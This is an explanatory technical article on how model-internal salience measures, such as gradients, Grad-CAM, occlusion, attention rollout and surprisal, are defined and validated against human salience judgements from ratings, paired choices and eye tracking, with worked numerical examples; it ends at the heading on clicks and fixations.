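# Validating model-internal salience measures against human salience judgements

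## What salience means in people and in neural networks

Salience is the degree to which an item stands out, to a given observer or system, from the others present. A red berry among green leaves is salient to most people, as is a shout in a quiet street. A model-internal salience measure is a rule that converts numbers from inside an artificial neural network into a score for each item in the input, such as a patch of a photograph, a word in a sentence or a concept that the network represents. To validate such a measure against people, a researcher collects human judgements of what stands out in the same material and measures how closely the two rankings agree.

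People and vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, can rank the objects in a scene differently. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (Wen, Madinei and Eckstein, 2026) used an image generator to delete objects from scenes one at a time, asked people to describe in a sentence what might be happening, and ranked the objects by how much their removal changed the descriptions. In a photograph containing a fishing rod and a white bird, the rod ranked first for people, who wrote about fishing equipment when it was present and "a bunch of trash" when it was removed. None of the 19 vision-language models tested with the same procedure ranked the rod first. Wen and colleagues attribute this to size, since the bird covers a much larger area of the picture.

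The rod is an extreme case of a common pattern. Over 307 scenes, two groups of people agreed on the top object 73 per cent of the time, while the models agreed with people 57 to 65 per cent of the time. For the full orderings, the average Kendall's tau (a rank correlation that runs from -1 to 1) was 0.58 between the two human groups and 0.37 to 0.51 between the models and people.

People and models were both instructed to leave out objects that do not help in understanding the scene, so the results do not quite show that these models miss what stands out to people. A thin rod can be essential to understanding a scene without catching anyone's eye. The models' rankings also came from their finished descriptions, so they do not measure anything inside the network.

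### Four senses of the word

Psychologists who study visual search mostly use "salience" to mean contrast. *Terms of debate* (Liesefeld, Lamy and colleagues, 2024), a glossary negotiated by attention researchers with rival theories, defines salience as the local feature contrast of a stimulus. A red bar, for example, is salient only if its neighbours are another colour. Salience in this sense is also a matter of degree. Liesefeld and colleagues point out that nobody knows at what level an item becomes "salient", but that it is often less controversial to say one item is more salient than another, particularly when both differ from their surroundings in the same way, such as in colour. This is a good reason to compare rankings instead of yes-or-no labels.

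Other researchers use "salience" to mean whatever draws the eyes. *High visual salience of alert signals can lead to a counterintuitive increase* measures it as the time between a stimulus appearing and the start of the first fixation on it, when the gaze comes to rest there. This measure puts a light and a sound on one scale, even though they share no physical unit. But it risks being circular, because if the only evidence that an object is salient is that people looked at it, its salience cannot explain why they looked. *Search Efficiency Drives Reference Production Across Modalities, But Colour Is Special* describes salience as an "overloaded term" that mostly just renames a behavioural observation. Looking at something is also different from judging that it stands out. Koehler and colleagues had 100 observers pick the most salient spot in each image, and recorded eye movements in separate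 tasks. *Visual Saliency Prediction and Evaluation across Different Perceptual Tasks* singles out that dataset because computer models of salience usually aim to predict gaze rather than explicit judgements.

Salience can also mean how much something matters to a task, which is better called importance. The fishing rod is one example. Another is a faint shadow on an X-ray, which may determine a diagnosis even if it is the least conspicuous thing on the film.

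The fourth sense is influence on a network's output. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024), a teaching chapter, explains it through an early experiment by Zeiler and Fergus on a network that sorts photographs into classes. They slid a small grey square across a picture and recorded how far the network's score for a class fell at each position. The square made little difference over most of the picture, but the score for the class "Pomeranian" depended very strongly on the dog's face. This procedure does not measure contrast or eye movements, so a dull patch of background could rank as most salient if the score depended on it.

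These four quantities coincide often enough that one word is still used for all of them, but they do differ, and by amounts that vary between observers. In Wen and colleagues' data, the models' importance scores followed an object's size, closeness to the centre and low-level contrast more than people's scores did, while people's scores depended more on whether the object was a person.

### Stimulus-driven and goal-directed attention

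A driver can decide to watch the road and ignore the billboards, but may still glance at a bright flashing light without meaning to. *Visual Selection* uses these examples to distinguish stimulus-driven (bottom-up) attention, where the properties of the scene determine what is selected, from goal-directed attention, where the observer's aims determine it. *Attention Modulates Stimulus Representations in Neural Feature Dimension Maps* gives the example of a gardener looking for green weeds in a strawberry bush. The goal makes everything green relevant, but a red strawberry or a darting hummingbird may still capture the gardener's attention. In the theory the paper describes, the brain adds each location's relevance and salience to get its priority, and the locations with the highest priority receive further processing.

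A strong goal can keep people from noticing a strong stimulus. *Attention*, a taxonomy of how researchers use that word, gives the example of a gorilla in a basketball game, which is normally very salient but which people overlook when they are following the ball. Liesefeld and colleagues add another influence, selection history, which covers the effects of past experience. For example, a colour that has repeatedly come with a reward still attracts attention when it no longer matters. Some researchers count selection history as "top-down" along with goals, while others reserve the term for goals alone. Liesefeld and colleagues regard the dispute as mainly semantic and ask authors to state which usage they follow.

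The instructions people receive change the human data that networks are compared with. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 49 students looking at 200 photographs. Twenty-two students described the scene in general, and 27 chose a person in the picture and said what that person was paying attention to. The two groups' average gaze maps for the same photograph had a rank correlation of 0.66, so they were similar but not interchangeable. Some of the difference must come from using different students for the two tasks. *Task-dependence in scene perception* tested a program that predicts where people look when they have no particular task. Its predictions fitted viewers who were making a general guess about a picture somewhat better than viewers who were counting objects in it, although the difference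 was statistically reliable only for counting animals.

Networks are trained for tasks too, classifiers to name objects and captioning networks to produce descriptions. A classifier's scores might therefore differ from the gaze of people who are idly browsing for the sole reason that the scores are shaped by a goal, while the gaze is closer to stimulus-driven attention.

### The network vocabulary

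A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer uses the numbers from the previous layer to compute new ones, and these numbers are called activations. Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many image networks cut a picture into square patches and treat each patch as a token.

The network's final layer produces one score per class in a classifier, or one per possible next token in a language model. Rescaling these scores so that they add up to one gives the output probabilities.

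A gradient measures how much an output would change if an earlier number changed by a tiny amount. If a pixel has a large gradient for "Pomeranian", making it slightly brighter or darker would change the Pomeranian score a lot. Gradients are popular largely because they take little compute. Bau explains that the sliding grey square requires hundreds of runs of the network for a single picture, while one backward pass through the layers yields the gradient for every pixel.

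An attention weight is the share that one position in a network gives to another when it combines information. The captioning networks of Christian and colleagues divide a photograph into a 14 by 14 grid and, for each word of the caption, spread their weights over the 196 cells. Averaging over the words gives one map per picture. The weight is only a step in a calculation. Its name suggests that the network attends as a person does, but whether the weight resembles human attention in any respect has to be tested by experiment. In that study, the two networks whose maps best matched human gaze came close to where people look, but their maps changed less between the two tasks than people's gaze did, so they missed part of the effect of a goal.

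Christian and colleagues also distinguish active from passive attention. Attention weights are active because they alter the computation as it runs, whereas a gradient map is passive because someone computes it to find out which features drove the output, without changing that output.

### Two kinds of saliency map

"Saliency" is the usual spelling in computer science, where "saliency map" has two uses. In the older use, the map predicts where people will look. The best-known method, by Itti, Koch and Niebur, marks the places in an image where brightness, colour or orientation contrasts with the immediate surroundings. It needs only the image, and researchers can check its predictions against recorded eye movements.

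In the other use, the map shows what influenced a network's output. Each map is specific to one network and one output, so a photograph of a dog beside a car has one map for "Pomeranian" and another for "car wheel". Such a map is correct if the network's score depends on the highlighted region, regardless of where people look.

Maps of human salience and maps of influence in a network are hard to tell apart because both are usually printed as bright patches over a photograph. A reader who knows the human kind may take a glow over a dog's face to mean that the network looked at the face as a person would. The opposite mistake is to reject an influence map for not matching human gaze, which it was never meant to do. Within psychology, Liesefeld and colleagues would restrict the term further, keeping "salience map" for stimulus-driven contrast and using "priority map" wherever goals or experience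 play a part.

Wen and colleagues measured both kinds of salience in a single paper, and they warn readers not to confuse them. They used a contrast-based map to measure how conspicuous each object was. For one of their models, they also computed three maps of influence from attention weights and gradients, and compared these with importance scores obtained by removing objects. The average Kendall's tau was negative for all three maps, between -0.34 and -0.24, so objects that scored high on these maps tended weakly to be ones whose removal changed little. The way they condensed the maps may have contributed to this, since they kept only the highest value over all the words of a description and then the highest value within each object. Even so, the result is a reason not to speak of "the network's ranking" without naming the measure that produced it.

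### What a validation consists of

Any validation needs a model measure, a human measure, and a stated reason why the two should agree, but researchers often leave out the reason.

*Structuring Quantitative Image Analysis with Object Prominence* (2024) has all three. The model measure is the contrast-based method of Itti and colleagues, and the human measure is the attention of 54 people who viewed each image for ten seconds. The stated reason is that viewers should attend more to the objects that the maker of a picture gives prominence. To test this, the researchers prepared two versions of every image that differed only in one prominent object, and divided each image into an 8 by 8 grid. Attention rose in the cells where the algorithm predicted greater prominence. The design is persuasive because the rest of the picture stays the same, so a general habit such as looking at the middle cannot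 produce the effect.

That study had reason to expect agreement because its algorithm was designed to model human attention. A score computed from a classifier's gradients has no such purpose, so researchers need another argument for expecting it to match human judgements. One possible argument is that the network learned from captions, and people write captions about what stood out to them. Another is that only one region of the image could settle the answer to the task, for a person or for a network. Christian and colleagues argue from the design of captioning networks, in which one part extracts features from the image and another selects among them based on the words produced so far. They treat the two parts as separate hypotheses about what drives human gaze. Without such an argument, low agreement with human judgements could result from a problem with the measure, the network or the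 human data.

Human salience judgements are not a fixed standard either. Liesefeld and colleagues call the search for agreed measures of salience "surprisingly arduous", and note that it is unclear whether the existing behavioural methods agree. *Signal suppression makes search less effortful* makes a similar point about perceived salience, noting that claims about its effects are difficult to test without an agreed tool for measuring it. People also differ in what they find salient. *Relative Saliency and Ranking* (2018) starts from the observation that observers agree more about some objects than about others, and treats salience as a matter of rank.

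One reason to check salience measures against human judgements is to learn what a model is responding to. Nobody can follow the millions of multiplications behind a classification, so a salience score is a convenient summary, provided that a high score means what readers think it means. Researchers can test this on cases where people are confident about what stands out, before relying on the score in cases where people are not.

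The other reason is to learn whether a model selects what people would, which matters most when it is choosing on somebody's behalf. *Focus Where It Counts* (2026) presents a system that describes scenes to people with low vision and uses a salience network to order the objects. Its developers tried two other salience networks in its place and changed nothing else. Scores on conventional measures of caption quality were comparable, and a few rose slightly. Scores on the two measures most closely tied to human judgements of salience were worse, and the descriptions sometimes put less important things before critical ones. A listener might then hear about a shop window before a bicycle on the pavement, even though the description scores well on the conventional measures.

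## Defining a salience measure inside the network

A salience measure is a formula, and two sensible formulas can rank the same inputs to the same network differently. A network with three inputs is enough to show it. Suppose that it computes

f = 3a + b + max(0, c − 2)

and receives a = 0.1, b = 2 and c = 1.5. The last term is a threshold that adds nothing until c rises above 2. Many image networks contain huge numbers of similar units, called rectified linear units or ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Here the output is 0.3 + 2 + 0 = 2.3, and three common measures produce three rankings.

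| Measure | a | b | c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 | 0 | a, b, c |
| Gradient times input | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | b, a, c |
| Activation magnitude | 0.1 | 2 | 1.5 | b, c, a |

The gradient ranks inputs by how much the output would change if each input moved by the same tiny amount, so a comes first because the network multiplies it by 3. Gradient times input ranks them by how much each contributes to the present output, compared with an input of zero, so b comes first because it contributes 2 of the 2.3. Activation magnitude ranks signals by size, whether or not the network uses them, so c comes second even though setting it to zero would not change the output.

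All three calculations are correct, but their agreement with human rankings could differ greatly. If people ranked the inputs b, c, a, Kendall's tau would be 1 for activation magnitude, 0.33 for gradient times input and −0.33 for the gradient. A researcher therefore has to decide which question the human judgements answer and choose the measure accordingly.

The gradient ranking also depends on units. If someone recorded *a* in tenths, its value would be 1 and its multiplier 0.3, and the gradient would rank *b* first. Gradient times input would stay the same. The choice of units matters little for pixels, which share a scale, but it matters a lot for a table that mixes heart rates with ages.

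### Gradients and gradient times input

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from the case where the gradient plainly works. If a class score were just a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would give the pixel's importance. A real network's score is more complicated, but close to any given picture I₀ it behaves almost like a weighted sum:

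S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The salience of a pixel is the absolute value of its entry in w. A colour pixel has three entries, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues used the largest of their absolute values.

The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) describes a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, even though the input raised the output from 0 to 1. Researchers call this saturation. A dog's face might be so clear that slight changes to it don't change the score, even though removing it would ruin the classification. A zero gradient can therefore mean either that an input has not reached its threshold, like c in the example, or that it has already had its full effect.

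Gradient maps also tend to look speckled. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) moved in small steps from a photograph to a slightly altered copy. The copy looked identical to the human eye and the network classified every step correctly, yet the gradient of a single pixel fluctuated sharply along the way, so a ranking of pixels by gradient at any one step may be partly accidental. Smilkov and colleagues leave open the possibility that the scattered pixels are central to the network's decision, in which case the map would be accurate even though it looks wrong to people.

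Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the value of the input itself:

R = x × ∂S/∂x

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses two investments to explain the difference between local and global attribution. Suppose a model predicts future capital as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, and somebody has put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into x₂. But x₁ contributes $105,000 to the total and x₂ only $10,000. The gradient is the local attribution and the contribution is the global one, which Ancona and colleagues think people usually want from an explanation.

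For text, the network receives each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Multiplying each entry of the embedding by its gradient and summing the products gives one number per word. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) proposes calling the gradient alone "sensitivity" and keeping "saliency" for measures that also use the input's value. Few image researchers follow this usage, under which the map of Simonyan and colleagues would not count as saliency.

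Smilkov and colleagues note that if the gradients are multiplied by the input and black has the value 0, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network recognises the ball correctly. The multiplication can also copy a sharp edge from the photograph onto the map when the gradients contain none. Because edges attract human attention too, this could raise the map's agreement with people for a reason unrelated to the network.

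Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging the gradient over a series of inputs. It starts from a neutral baseline x̄, often an all-black picture, and moves in a straight line to the real input:

R = (x − x̄) × (average of ∂S/∂x along the line)

The scores of all the inputs add up exactly to the difference between the network's output for the real input and its output for the baseline, but someone has to choose the baseline.

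Some measures with different names are the same calculation. Ancona and colleagues proved that a common version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, equals gradient times input when a network's only non-linear units are ReLUs. If both measures match human judgements on such a network, the two matches count as one result.

### Guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad

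Two popular methods try to clean up the speckle. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced to visualise what networks learn, changes how the gradient travels backwards through each ReLU. If y is the number that entered the ReLU and R is the gradient arriving from above, the rule is:

pass R back if y > 0 and R > 0; otherwise pass back 0

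An ordinary gradient uses only the condition on y. The extra condition removes every negative influence during the backward pass, so a pixel stands out if it feeds the output through positive links alone. The maps look crisp and often resemble a line drawing of the object.

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) showed why. They analysed a three-layer convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors called filters across a picture. The network had random weights, so it could not recognise anything. They proved that with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input picture, whichever class the researcher asks about, while the ordinary gradient gives random noise. When they tested a trained network on a photograph of a tabby cat, the guided maps stayed almost the same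 across classes picked at random, while the gradient maps changed greatly.

This is a serious problem for validation because a map that partly reproduces the photograph will contain the outlines that people notice. It may therefore agree with human judgements even if it contains little information about the network's decision.

SmoothGrad leaves the backward pass alone and averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the picture:

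M̂(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise)

A pixel stands out if the score is sensitive to it across similar pictures. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range usually worked well, and that using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that adding noise pushes some pixels outside the range of possible values, where the network's behaviour means little, and that this adds new noise to the map.

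Smilkov and colleagues had no correct answer to compare their maps with, so they judged them by eye, partly by whether the highlights fell on the object and not the background. That was reasonable for developing a visualisation, but it means SmoothGrad's settings already favour maps that look right to people, which may account for some of its later agreement with human judgements.

### Class activation mapping

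Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the calculation from pixels to features. Inside a convolutional network, each filter produces a feature map, which is a small grid of activations showing where in the picture its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, gives each feature map A(k) a weight and adds the weighted maps together:

weight(k) = average over the grid of ∂S/∂A(k)

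map = max(0, Σ weight(k) × A(k))

The method highlights areas containing features that raise the class score. Unlike guided backpropagation, it separates classes well. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map covers the cat but not the dog.

But the map is coarse. The last convolutional layer of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used has a 14 by 14 grid, so in a picture 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide. A fishing rod thinner than that shares its score with the water behind it. Earlier layers often have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from those layers distinguish classes less well. Setting negative values to zero also discards evidence against the class. And Bau points out that no theory justifies averaging the gradients over the grid, which researchers do because it works in practice.

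Selvaraju and colleagues restored the fine detail by multiplying the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. Given what Nie and colleagues found, much of that detail probably comes from the photograph.

### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces part of the input and measures how far the score falls:

R = S(x) − S(x with the item replaced)

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) slides a grey square across an image and measures how the network's output changes as each part is covered. An important advantage of this method for comparisons with people is that a researcher can remove a whole object or word and score exactly the item that people judged.

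The score depends on what replaces the item. Bau asks why one should use a grey square rather than a blur or a circle, and there is no general answer. The size of the square matters too. When Ancona and colleagues occluded the same photograph with patches of several sizes, the map concentrated on the main subject only when the patches were large. They also mention an elaborate version of occlusion that takes hours for a single image.

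A deeper problem is that items can be redundant. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", and either word is enough for a negative verdict, deleting one of them changes nothing, so both score zero even though the verdict depends on having at least one. Ancona and colleagues observed a similar effect in a network that reads handwritten digits. They deleted pixels in the order given by occlusion and, separately, by integrated gradients. The occlusion order changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the integrated-gradients order had the larger effect. They conclude that occlusion is better at finding the few pixels that matter most individually, and integrated gradients at measuring the combined effect of many pixels.

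### Attention weights, rollout and norms

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, contains several attention units called heads in each layer. Each head compares a vector for the receiving position (the query, q) with a vector for every position that might supply information (the keys, k), and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

attention weight = softmax(q·k / √d), where d is the length of the vectors

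A word is salient if it supplies a large share of the information that another position receives. The shares add up to one even when no word is useful, so a large share alone does not show that a word matters. In higher layers, the vector at a word's position also represents more than that word, because earlier layers have mixed in information from the rest of the sentence.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how much this mixing matters. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder, recorded the effect on the probability of the correct answer, and compared the resulting ranking with the attention weights. The average rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer,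 −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

Their remedy, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the original words. A transformer layer adds the result of attention to the vector that was already there, so they gave half the weight to attention (W) and half to each position's own earlier vector, represented by the identity matrix (I). They then multiplied the layers together:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

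rollout(layer l) = A(l) × rollout(layer l − 1)

If a word passes half its information to a middle position, and that position passes on 40 per cent, the path carries 20 per cent. Rollout adds up all such paths. In the last layer, its correlation with the placeholder test was 0.71. This success may not extend to other tasks. For a transformer that classifies sentence sentiment, Abnar and Zuidema compared attention with input gradients instead, and the last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout.

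Rollout tracks only the information that attention moves between positions. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) says that its terms "information flow" and "influence" refer to rollout's calculation, not to how the network's internal vectors change. The method also ignores the output. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout estimates what reaches the position from which the classifier reads its answer, regardless of which class scores highest. A picture of a dog beside a car would get the same rollout map for the class "dog" as for the class "car".

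In models that write text from left to right, each position can draw only on earlier ones, so a salience score could reflect an input's position rather than its importance. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout will be biased towards the first words in such models. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a model that reads pictures and writes text, and found large artefacts at the opposite end, where the last two image patches received most of the score.

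Attention weights leave out something else as well. A head multiplies each weight by a vector computed from the word, which can be long or short. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure the length, or norm, of the product:

norm-weighted attention = ‖α × v‖, where α is the weight and v the transformed vector

Under this measure, a word stands out if it adds a large vector to the sum. Kobayashi and colleagues tested this on BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier studies had found that BERT gives very large attention weights to punctuation and to the special token that separates two passages. But the vectors for these tokens were short. For the separator, weights and vector lengths had a rank correlation of −0.69, and the contributions to the sum were mostly small. BERT seems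 to use the large weights as a way of taking in almost nothing from these tokens.

Kobayashi and colleagues also found that rarer words tend to have longer vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector length was 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and attention weight was 0.06. If people also find rare words striking, norm-weighted attention could agree with their judgements for that reason alone, so a comparison should check how well rarity predicts those judgements by itself. The measure also gives high scores to two long vectors that point in opposite directions, even though they cancel out in the sum.

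### Activation magnitude and surprisal

Activation magnitude needs no gradient and no attention weight. It is either the activation of one neuron or the length of the whole vector of activations at a position:

magnitude = ‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + …)

An item stands out if it produces large activations. But later layers may not use those activations, just as the example network does not use c. Bau notes that in Zeiler and Fergus's pictures, the places where individual neurons responded strongly seemed unrelated to those where covering the image affected the class score. Neurons also differ in their usual range, so an activation of 5 might be exceptional for one and normal for another. Comparing each neuron's activation with its own average over many inputs reduces this problem.

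Surprisal applies to models that predict text, and it comes from the output probabilities:

surprisal = −log₂ p(token | the text before it)

A token with a probability of 1 in 2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. A word stands out on this measure if the model assigned it a low probability. Surprisal is closer to the psychologist's idea of contrast than most of the other measures because it compares an item with its surroundings.

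Surprisal can be a poor measure of salience because unexpected words are often unimportant. A misspelling or an unusual surname can have a higher surprisal than the word most important to an argument. Repetition lowers surprisal, so a name that appears in every sentence of a story may score low by the end, even though readers would say it stands out. Surprisal also depends only on the preceding text, while people usually judge salience after reading the whole passage.

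### The salience of a neuron for a concept

The measures so far score parts of one input. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) instead scores the link between a neuron and a concept over a whole dataset. The paper looks for "grandmother cells", which are neurons that respond to only one concept. It searches TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, using records from a hospital emergency department. The concepts are diagnostic codes, such as the one for transport accidents.

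They began with mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about whether the concept is present. For each concept, they calculated the share p of all neurons whose mutual information is at least as high as the given neuron's. Then:

saliency = −log p

selectivity = saliency for this concept ÷ total saliency for all concepts

Knauer and Rodner call the saliency score "surprisal", but the probability in it reflects a neuron's rank, not the prediction of a token. With 192 neurons in each of 12 layers, the top neuron has a p of 1/2,304 and therefore a saliency of 7.74, however weak its link to the concept.

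The test against chance assumes that no neuron prefers any concept. Under this assumption, the probability of a saliency at least this high is p, and the probability of a selectivity of at least s among C concepts is (1 − s) to the power C − 1. Knauer and Rodner multiply the smaller probability by 2NC, where N is the number of neurons, to correct for the number of pairs they searched. Since p is at least 1/N, saliency alone cannot bring the corrected value below 2C, which is far above any threshold for significance. They acknowledge that the result effectively depends on selectivity. For one of the four prediction tasks, the selected neuron had the highest possible saliency but a selectivity of 0.30, and its corrected p-value was 1.00.

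The selected neuron was significant on two of the tasks. One neuron tracked congenital malformations with a selectivity of 0.73, and another tracked transport accidents with 0.62. Neither responded almost exclusively to one concept, so Knauer and Rodner conclude they did not find a grandmother cell. They also warn that the test treats neurons and concepts as independent, although neurons in a layer are connected and some diagnoses are subtypes of others.

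*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) fixed several of these problems. It defines saliency as the mutual information itself, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so that a weak link gets a low score even if it is the strongest available. The significance test shuffles the patients' diagnoses many times and counts how often a shuffled dataset gives a score at least as high as the real one. Each shuffle keeps a patient's diagnoses together, which preserves the relations between them. Fewer than 1 per cent of neurons were both significantly salient and significantly selective. The top concepts also changed, and now included depressive episodes and heart failure. The new definition may not be the cause of these differences, because the researchers also used a newer version of TabPFN and dropped rare diagnoses.

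A significant score shows that a neuron carries information about a concept, but the network's predictions might not depend on that neuron. The score also doesn't measure how strongly the concept stands out in a single record, which is what people could judge. Ranking the concepts active for a single input requires a different readout, such as the Jacobian lens for language models.

### Choices to fix before seeing human data

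After picking a measure, a researcher still has to choose the layer, the attention head, the output to explain, the baseline, how to treat signs and how to pool pixels or tokens into items. BERT's 144 heads, with or without norms and with three ways of pooling, already give 864 rankings. Some of these will match a small set of human judgements by luck, so the researcher needs to record the choices before anyone looks at the human data.

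The *Appendix to "Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity"* describes a comparison of image networks with human attention. The researchers computed every salience map for the top predicted class, took class activation maps from the last convolutional layer and used 30 noisy copies for SmoothGrad. For each network and measure, they also tried a range of blurring widths and kept the one that correlated best with the human maps, using the same 25 images for which they reported the correlation. This can inflate the correlations, but comparisons between measures are fairer because the width was chosen this way for all of them. Choosing the width on some images and testing it on others would have avoided the problem.

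The best layer depends on the measure. In Abnar and Zuidema's experiment, raw attention worked best in the first layer and rollout in the last. Researchers usually average across heads, although this can obscure the signal from a single relevant head. Selecting that head is legitimate if the evidence for it comes from separate data.

The output to explain might be the class that the network predicted, the correct class, or the difference between two classes. It also matters whether the researcher uses the raw score or the probability. When Simonyan and colleagues generated pictures to represent a class, they maximised the raw score, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Similarly, a pixel may rank high for the probability of "dog" because it lowers the score for "wolf". With a language model, the researcher has to specify which token to explain.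 If people were looking around with no task in mind, no output is the obvious counterpart, so the researcher has to justify the choice.

In the three-input network, the integrated gradients scores depend on the baseline. With a baseline of zero for every input, the scores for a, b and c are 0.3, 2 and 0, the same as gradient times input. If the baseline for c is 3, perhaps because that is its usual value, its score becomes −1, because lowering c from 3 to 1.5 reduces the output by 1. The ranking by absolute value is then b, c, a, but the signed scores still put c last.

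Whether to keep the sign of the scores depends on what people were asked to mark. If they marked what supports the label "dog", only positive scores correspond to their answers. If they marked whatever stands out, that could include strong evidence against "dog", so absolute values make more sense. For gradients, the sign may just reflect colour. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a dark ball on a bright background gives a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background gives a positive one.

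The choice of pooling rule alone can reverse a ranking. If a bird covers 500 pixels with a score of 0.1 each, and a fishing rod covers 20 pixels with a score of 0.5 each, the bird ranks higher by the sum (50 to 10), but the rod ranks higher by the mean. Taking the highest pixel also favours the rod here, but relying on a single pixel is risky with speckled gradient maps, and large objects are more likely to contain a stray high value. Simonyan and colleagues warn that a gradient map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, and the mean over the whole object would then understate its salience. When a model splits a word into several tokens, the natural rule for surprisal is to sum over the tokens, because the sum is exactly the surprisal of the whole word. The mean would make a long rare word look more predictable than it was.

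## Collecting human salience judgements

Collecting human salience judgements involves as many decisions as defining a model-internal measure. A researcher must choose who judges, what they see, what question they answer and how they answer it, and each choice can change the resulting salience ranking. For example, the question alone might determine whether a person picks the fishing rod or the white bird as more salient.

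The table compares six common methods by what they require of one person, for a picture containing ten objects.

| Method | What one person does | What the answers give |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Rates each of the 10 objects | A score for each object |
| Full ranking | Puts all 10 objects in order | An order without distances |
| Paired choices | Chooses between two objects, 45 times | The share of people preferring each object in a pair |
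| Click | Clicks once on the picture | One vote for one place |
| Isolated patches | Rates small pieces without seeing the whole | A map of local meaning |
| Eye fixations | Looks for a few seconds while a camera records the gaze | A map of where the eyes rested, and when |

### Ratings and rankings

On a rating scale, people give each item a number, often from 1 to 7, for how much it stands out. Ratings are quick to collect because each one takes a few seconds and researchers can divide a large set of items among many people. But people use the numbers differently, so one person's 5 may mean the same as another's 3. Researchers usually correct for this by subtracting each person's average rating and dividing by the spread of their ratings. If some people saw duller pictures than others, this correction also removes the real difference between the pictures. People also tend to give several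 items the same rating. If someone gives seven of ten objects a 6, researchers can't use those ratings to rank the seven.

A full ranking avoids ties and can be used directly in a rank correlation, but it doesn't show how much the objects differ in salience. The top two might be almost equal or far apart. People are also usually more certain about the top and bottom of a list than about the middle, so many of the middle positions are close to guesses. Kendall's tau still gives a swap there the same weight as a swap at the top.

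### Paired choices and the Bradley-Terry model

Choosing between two items is easier than rating or ranking many. Borji, Sihite and Itti (2013), in *What stands out in a scene?*, had 70 people choose which of two objects stood out more. When there are more than two objects, the researcher has to combine the choices into one scale. The Bradley-Terry model does this by giving each item a positive score s:

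P(i chosen over j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

An item with a score of 4 should beat an item with a score of 1 in 4/(4 + 1) = 80 per cent of choices. Only the ratio matters, so scores of 8 and 2 give the same prediction. Logarithms turn the ratios into distances:

log(P / (1 − P)) = log sᵢ − log sⱼ

Suppose 30 people each compare every pair among a bird, a rod and a bag. The bird beats the rod 20 times to 10, the rod beats the bag 20 to 10, and the bird beats the bag 24 to 6. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce these results exactly. Real choices rarely fit this well, so a program searches for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. With these scores, each item's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, which here is 44 for the bird, 30 for the rod and 16 for the bag.

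The model assumes that one score per item is enough to predict people's choices, which may turn out to be false. If the bag had been chosen over the bird half the time, no set of scores would fit all three results. This could happen if people judged some pairs by colour and others by size. The scores also don't distinguish inconsistent choices from disagreement between people, since an 80 per cent preference could mean that everybody wavers or that a fifth of people always choose the other item.

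The number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for 10 items to 190 for 20. Researchers can leave some pairs out as long as a chain of comparisons links all the items. An item that wins every comparison would get an infinite score, so researchers often add a small number of made-up wins and losses to every item.

People also have to answer when neither item stands out to them, and in tests with a correct answer they can reach it by elimination. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, demonstrated this use of elimination in a common test of whether people understand a unit in an image network. People see pictures that activate the unit strongly and pictures that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new pictures activates it strongly. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of the range, which carry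 little information about the unit. Accuracy should have fallen to 50 per cent, but it was 60.0 per cent for one network and 53.6 per cent for another. An earlier study that used the proper examples had found 83 and 80 per cent. Subtracting each network's baseline leaves about 23 and 26 percentage points, so the network that seemed easier to understand ranks second.

### Clicks, patches and fixations

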